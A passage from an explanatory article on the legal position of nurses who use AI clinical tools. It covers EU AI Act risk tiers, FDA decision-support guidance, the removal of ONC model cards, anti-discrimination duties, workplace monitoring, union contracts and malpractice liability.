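- AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. This should cover most sepsis and deterioration alerts sold in the EU. The duties start on August 2, 2028.

The first route has an exception for software that only improves the result of a task a person has already completed. A company might claim the exception for a tool like KATE, which checks a priority level that the nurse has already chosen. But the exception does not apply to software that profiles people, and assessing a patient from her health data probably counts as profiling. A tool that drafts shift notes is less likely to be high-risk, unless its maker intends it to guide diagnosis or treatment.

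National authorities will enforce these duties and can fine companies and hospitals. A nurse can complain to the authorities, but the Act does not give her a right to damages from her employer.

### May I see the basis for its advice?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether a professional can check software's recommendations when it decides whether the software is a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. One of the four conditions for this exclusion is that the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, says the FDA's 2026 guidance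 keeps this framework.

A program that adds up a Braden score should pass that part of the test easily, but a trained sepsis model may not, especially when the patient could need immediate treatment. The FDA's 2022 guidance lists software that detects sepsis and alerts a professional as an example of a medical device.

The FDA published the 2026 guidance on January 6 and replaced it with a new version on January 29. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now addresses urgency mainly under the condition about independent review, because a professional may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation if the decision is time-critical. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. Neither the old guidance nor the new one specifies when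 a decision counts as time-critical. A two-minute decision about fluids presumably does, but a decision prompted by a deterioration alert 12 hours ahead might not.

The guidance also relaxed one requirement. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software previously had to offer a list of treatment options to stay outside the device rules. The FDA now says it will not enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't need to add inappropriate options just to make a list. But a list can remind a hurried nurse that there is an alternative, and a developer may be wrong that only one option is appropriate for every patient.

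The test does not give a nurse the right to demand an explanation. Software that fails it counts as a medical device, and the FDA can authorise a device whose reasoning no nurse can follow. The nurse then has to rely on the FDA's review instead of her own. AI tools that write notes get even less federal oversight. Raj Ratwani, a researcher at the hospital system MedStar Health, told HealthDay (2026) that there is "currently no safeguard in place" to vet them at the federal level.

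### The end of the federal "model card"

A second set of rules came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies EHRs. From January 2025, developers of certified EHRs had to give users access to 31 facts about any predictive tool they supplied, including who funded it, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and its known risks. People often call such a list a model card. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

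ONC proposed removing both requirements in December 2025 and finalized the removal in a rule, HTI-5, on October 28, 2026. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) gives the effective date as December 28. ONC removed 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had planned to remove, but it eliminated the model cards completely.

Its main reason was that clinicians rarely opened the cards, which is plausible, since a nurse with a septic patient has no time to read about training data. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) responds that the cards were mostly for hospital committees, which could read them before buying a tool and later compare the promises with the results. This argument is stronger, because a nurse benefits when a committee rejects a poor model even if she never sees the card.

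The American Hospital Association and the American College of Physicians had urged ONC to keep the cards, according to HealthDay. In the same article, a consultant to digital health companies countered that the old rules put "way too much burden" on EHR systems. The health department expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that ONC assumes developers will invest their savings in new technology rather than charge customers less. Hospitals may therefore have to do more checking for the same price.

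Developers can keep publishing the cards, and hospitals can require them in purchase contracts. A large health system probably has enough bargaining power to insist, but a nursing home or a small rural hospital may not. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

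### The rule against discrimination

ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. That rule, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits hospitals that receive federal health funding from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, these hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of these characteristics as inputs and reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

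The definition covers both paper tools and software that support clinical decisions. TriageGO uses a patient's age and sex, so a hospital that runs it has to consider whether those inputs lead to unfair priorities. The hospital does not have to stop using them, because age often matters medically.

The duty to search for risky tools leaves a gap, because a hospital looking only for race among the inputs could miss a tool that discriminates through other data. For example, the algorithm that used past health costs underestimated how sick Black patients were. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a tool, but someone would have to discover the discrimination first.

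Removing the model cards makes this harder, because they were a standard way for hospitals to learn what inputs a commercial model uses. A hospital can't check those inputs if the vendor won't disclose them. A nurse who suspects that a tool underestimates some patients can file a complaint with the Office for Civil Rights. Notes on several such patients would be more useful than a general impression.

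### May my employer use its data against me?

Private US hospitals can often use EHR logs in appraisals or discipline, because no general federal law stops them. About half the nurses in the Black Book Research poll said their employers used AI data in reviews or coaching. Federal labour law protects most private-sector nurses who act together to complain about such monitoring. It excludes supervisors, including some charge nurses, and state hospitals such as UC Davis, whose staff depend on state law.

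The Right to Override Act would prohibit hospitals from sharing data about how often an identifiable nurse follows or overrides AI. The ban would also cover data about groups small enough for colleagues to work out who is in them, such as the two nurses on a night shift. It has exceptions for telling patients about decisions in their care and for legal cases about malpractice or other violations.

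Two gaps would remain. The ban covers sharing the data, but the bill does not specify whether a manager who looks at a nurse's overrides on an internal dashboard is sharing it. The ban also covers only data about following or departing from a tool's output. A late blood pressure reading is not that kind of data, so the nurse who fell behind on her charting during an emergency would probably get no protection from a poor timeliness score.

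Hospitals also have good reasons to study overrides. The bill lets them review the AI's performance, which they could do without naming the nurses. A Medicare pilot of AI for approving treatment requests shows why it is useful to record both the AI's decision and the clinician's. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not.

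Other proposals would restrict monitoring in every industry. *Senators Markey and Schatz Introduce No Robot Bosses Act*, from Senator Markey's office, announces a federal bill on automated management and includes National Nurses United's support for it and for the Stop Spying Bosses Act. Neither bill is law. In 2025, California's legislature passed a No Robo Bosses Act that would have required employers to tell workers in advance about automated decision systems. HR Dive reports that Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting to "unfocused notification requirements" and "overly broad restrictions". He pointed to forthcoming privacy regulations as a partial alternative, but California's consumer privacy law generally does not cover non-profit employers, which include many hospitals.

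EU law is stricter on paper. The AI Act lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so from December 2027 a hospital will have to tell nurses and their representatives before it uses such a system. A dashboard that only counts late entries by a fixed rule may not qualify as AI under the Act, even though it can affect a nurse's career just as much. European data protection law applies to the dashboard whether or not it qualifies.

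### What can a union contract add?

A union contract can protect nurses before a legislature acts, and the union can usually take a breach to an arbitrator. The protection depends largely on the contract's wording. At UC Davis, the contract gave nurses the right to request a formal discussion before the BioButton launched, and the hospital then launched it anyway. The union could have claimed a breach if managers had refused to meet, but the contract gave it no further right once they had met.

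AI was also an issue in New York, where 15,000 nurses went on strike in January 2026. Mills Rodrigo describes picket signs such as "Pay me like one of your AI robots". He notes that National Nurses United accepts that AI could help its members and mainly opposes how hospitals have deployed it. Neither his article nor Truthdig's report on the aftermath mentions a contract term that limits hospitals' use of AI.

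When 12 nurses at Montefiore in the Bronx returned to work in February after a strike, they had to use software from a company called Datavant to send patient information to insurers. The nurses, who reviewed whether patients needed care and whether insurance covered it, thought the software would just help clear the backlog from the strike. They had to keep using it after the backlog was gone, and the hospital laid off all 12 in July. Montefiore denies that Datavant replaced them and calls the software non-clinical. A contract clause protecting nurses' clinical judgement would not have helped, because the dispute was about their jobs. They would have needed a separate clause on layoffs or on notice before new technology changes a role.

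The most useful contract clause for a ward nurse might ban discipline for a good-faith override if she has examined the patient and told a doctor of any serious concern. A second clause could keep override and charting data out of appraisals, except when misconduct is suspected. The hospital would probably resist this clause more, since it also needs to find nurses who neglect patients. Even if the Right to Override Act passed, it would leave stronger contract terms in place.

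### Who answers for harm?

A patient who sues for negligence in the United States generally has to show that someone failed to act as a reasonably careful professional would have, and that this caused the harm. Hospitals are usually liable for the negligence of nurses they employ. The patient can also sue the nurse personally, and the state nursing board can discipline the nurse separately.

A nurse who signs an AI-drafted note takes responsibility for its contents. Suppose the day nurse had signed the draft that described the confused surgical patient as "alert and oriented", and the night nurse had relied on it and seen her other patients first. The day nurse could hardly defend herself by saying that the software wrote the phrase. EHR logs could show how long she had the draft open, and 10 seconds would look bad in court. Her lawyer could respond that the hospital introduced the tool to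 save time and staffed the ward accordingly, which could shift some of the blame to the hospital.

Following an instruction is not a complete defence for a nurse. In *Norton v. Argonaut Insurance Company*, a Louisiana case from 1962, a nurse misread an unclear order and injected a baby with a heart drug that the doctor had meant to be given by mouth in a weaker liquid form. The baby died. The court found the nurse negligent because she had doubts about the order but did not call the doctor who wrote it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a nurse who doubts a sepsis protocol but starts the fluids without calling anyone.

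A nurse can also be liable for a wrong override. The Right to Override Act would protect her from her employer, but expressly not from a malpractice claim. This seems right, because a patient harmed by a careless override deserves compensation as much as one harmed when a nurse carelessly follows the tool. But it means she can be liable whether she follows the tool or overrides it, so her best protection is a record made at the time. A note such as "Dialysis catheter present, fluids held, physician called at 14:05" shows that she examined the patient and sought a decision.

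The hospital can itself be negligent if it buys a poor tool, ignores reports of errors or leaves nurses no time to check alerts. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider a hospital's own rules and accreditation standards as evidence of how it should have acted. A patient's lawyer might therefore cite the AI guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, even though the guidance is voluntary. The lawyer could also cite a hospital's sepsis protocol as evidence against a nurse.

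A company whose software recommended the wrong treatment could argue that the nurse's failure to override it was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. AB 2575 would have banned this argument for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the software, including hospitals. It would not have made the nurse immune from liability. California already prohibits defendants who developed, modified or used AI from claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but that rule does not stop them from blaming a nurse.

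A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A patient will be able to claim against a software manufacturer without proving negligence, but will still have to show that the software was defective and caused the patient harm.

US courts have not settled whether a nurse is negligent if she follows a wrong AI alert or overrides a correct one. Both cases above are more than 60 years old and concern human instructions and ordinary care. Judges will probably start from them, but they will have to decide how seriously a careful nurse should have taken an alert that is wrong seven times out of eight. Many malpractice claims settle privately, so nurses may wait years for a published decision.
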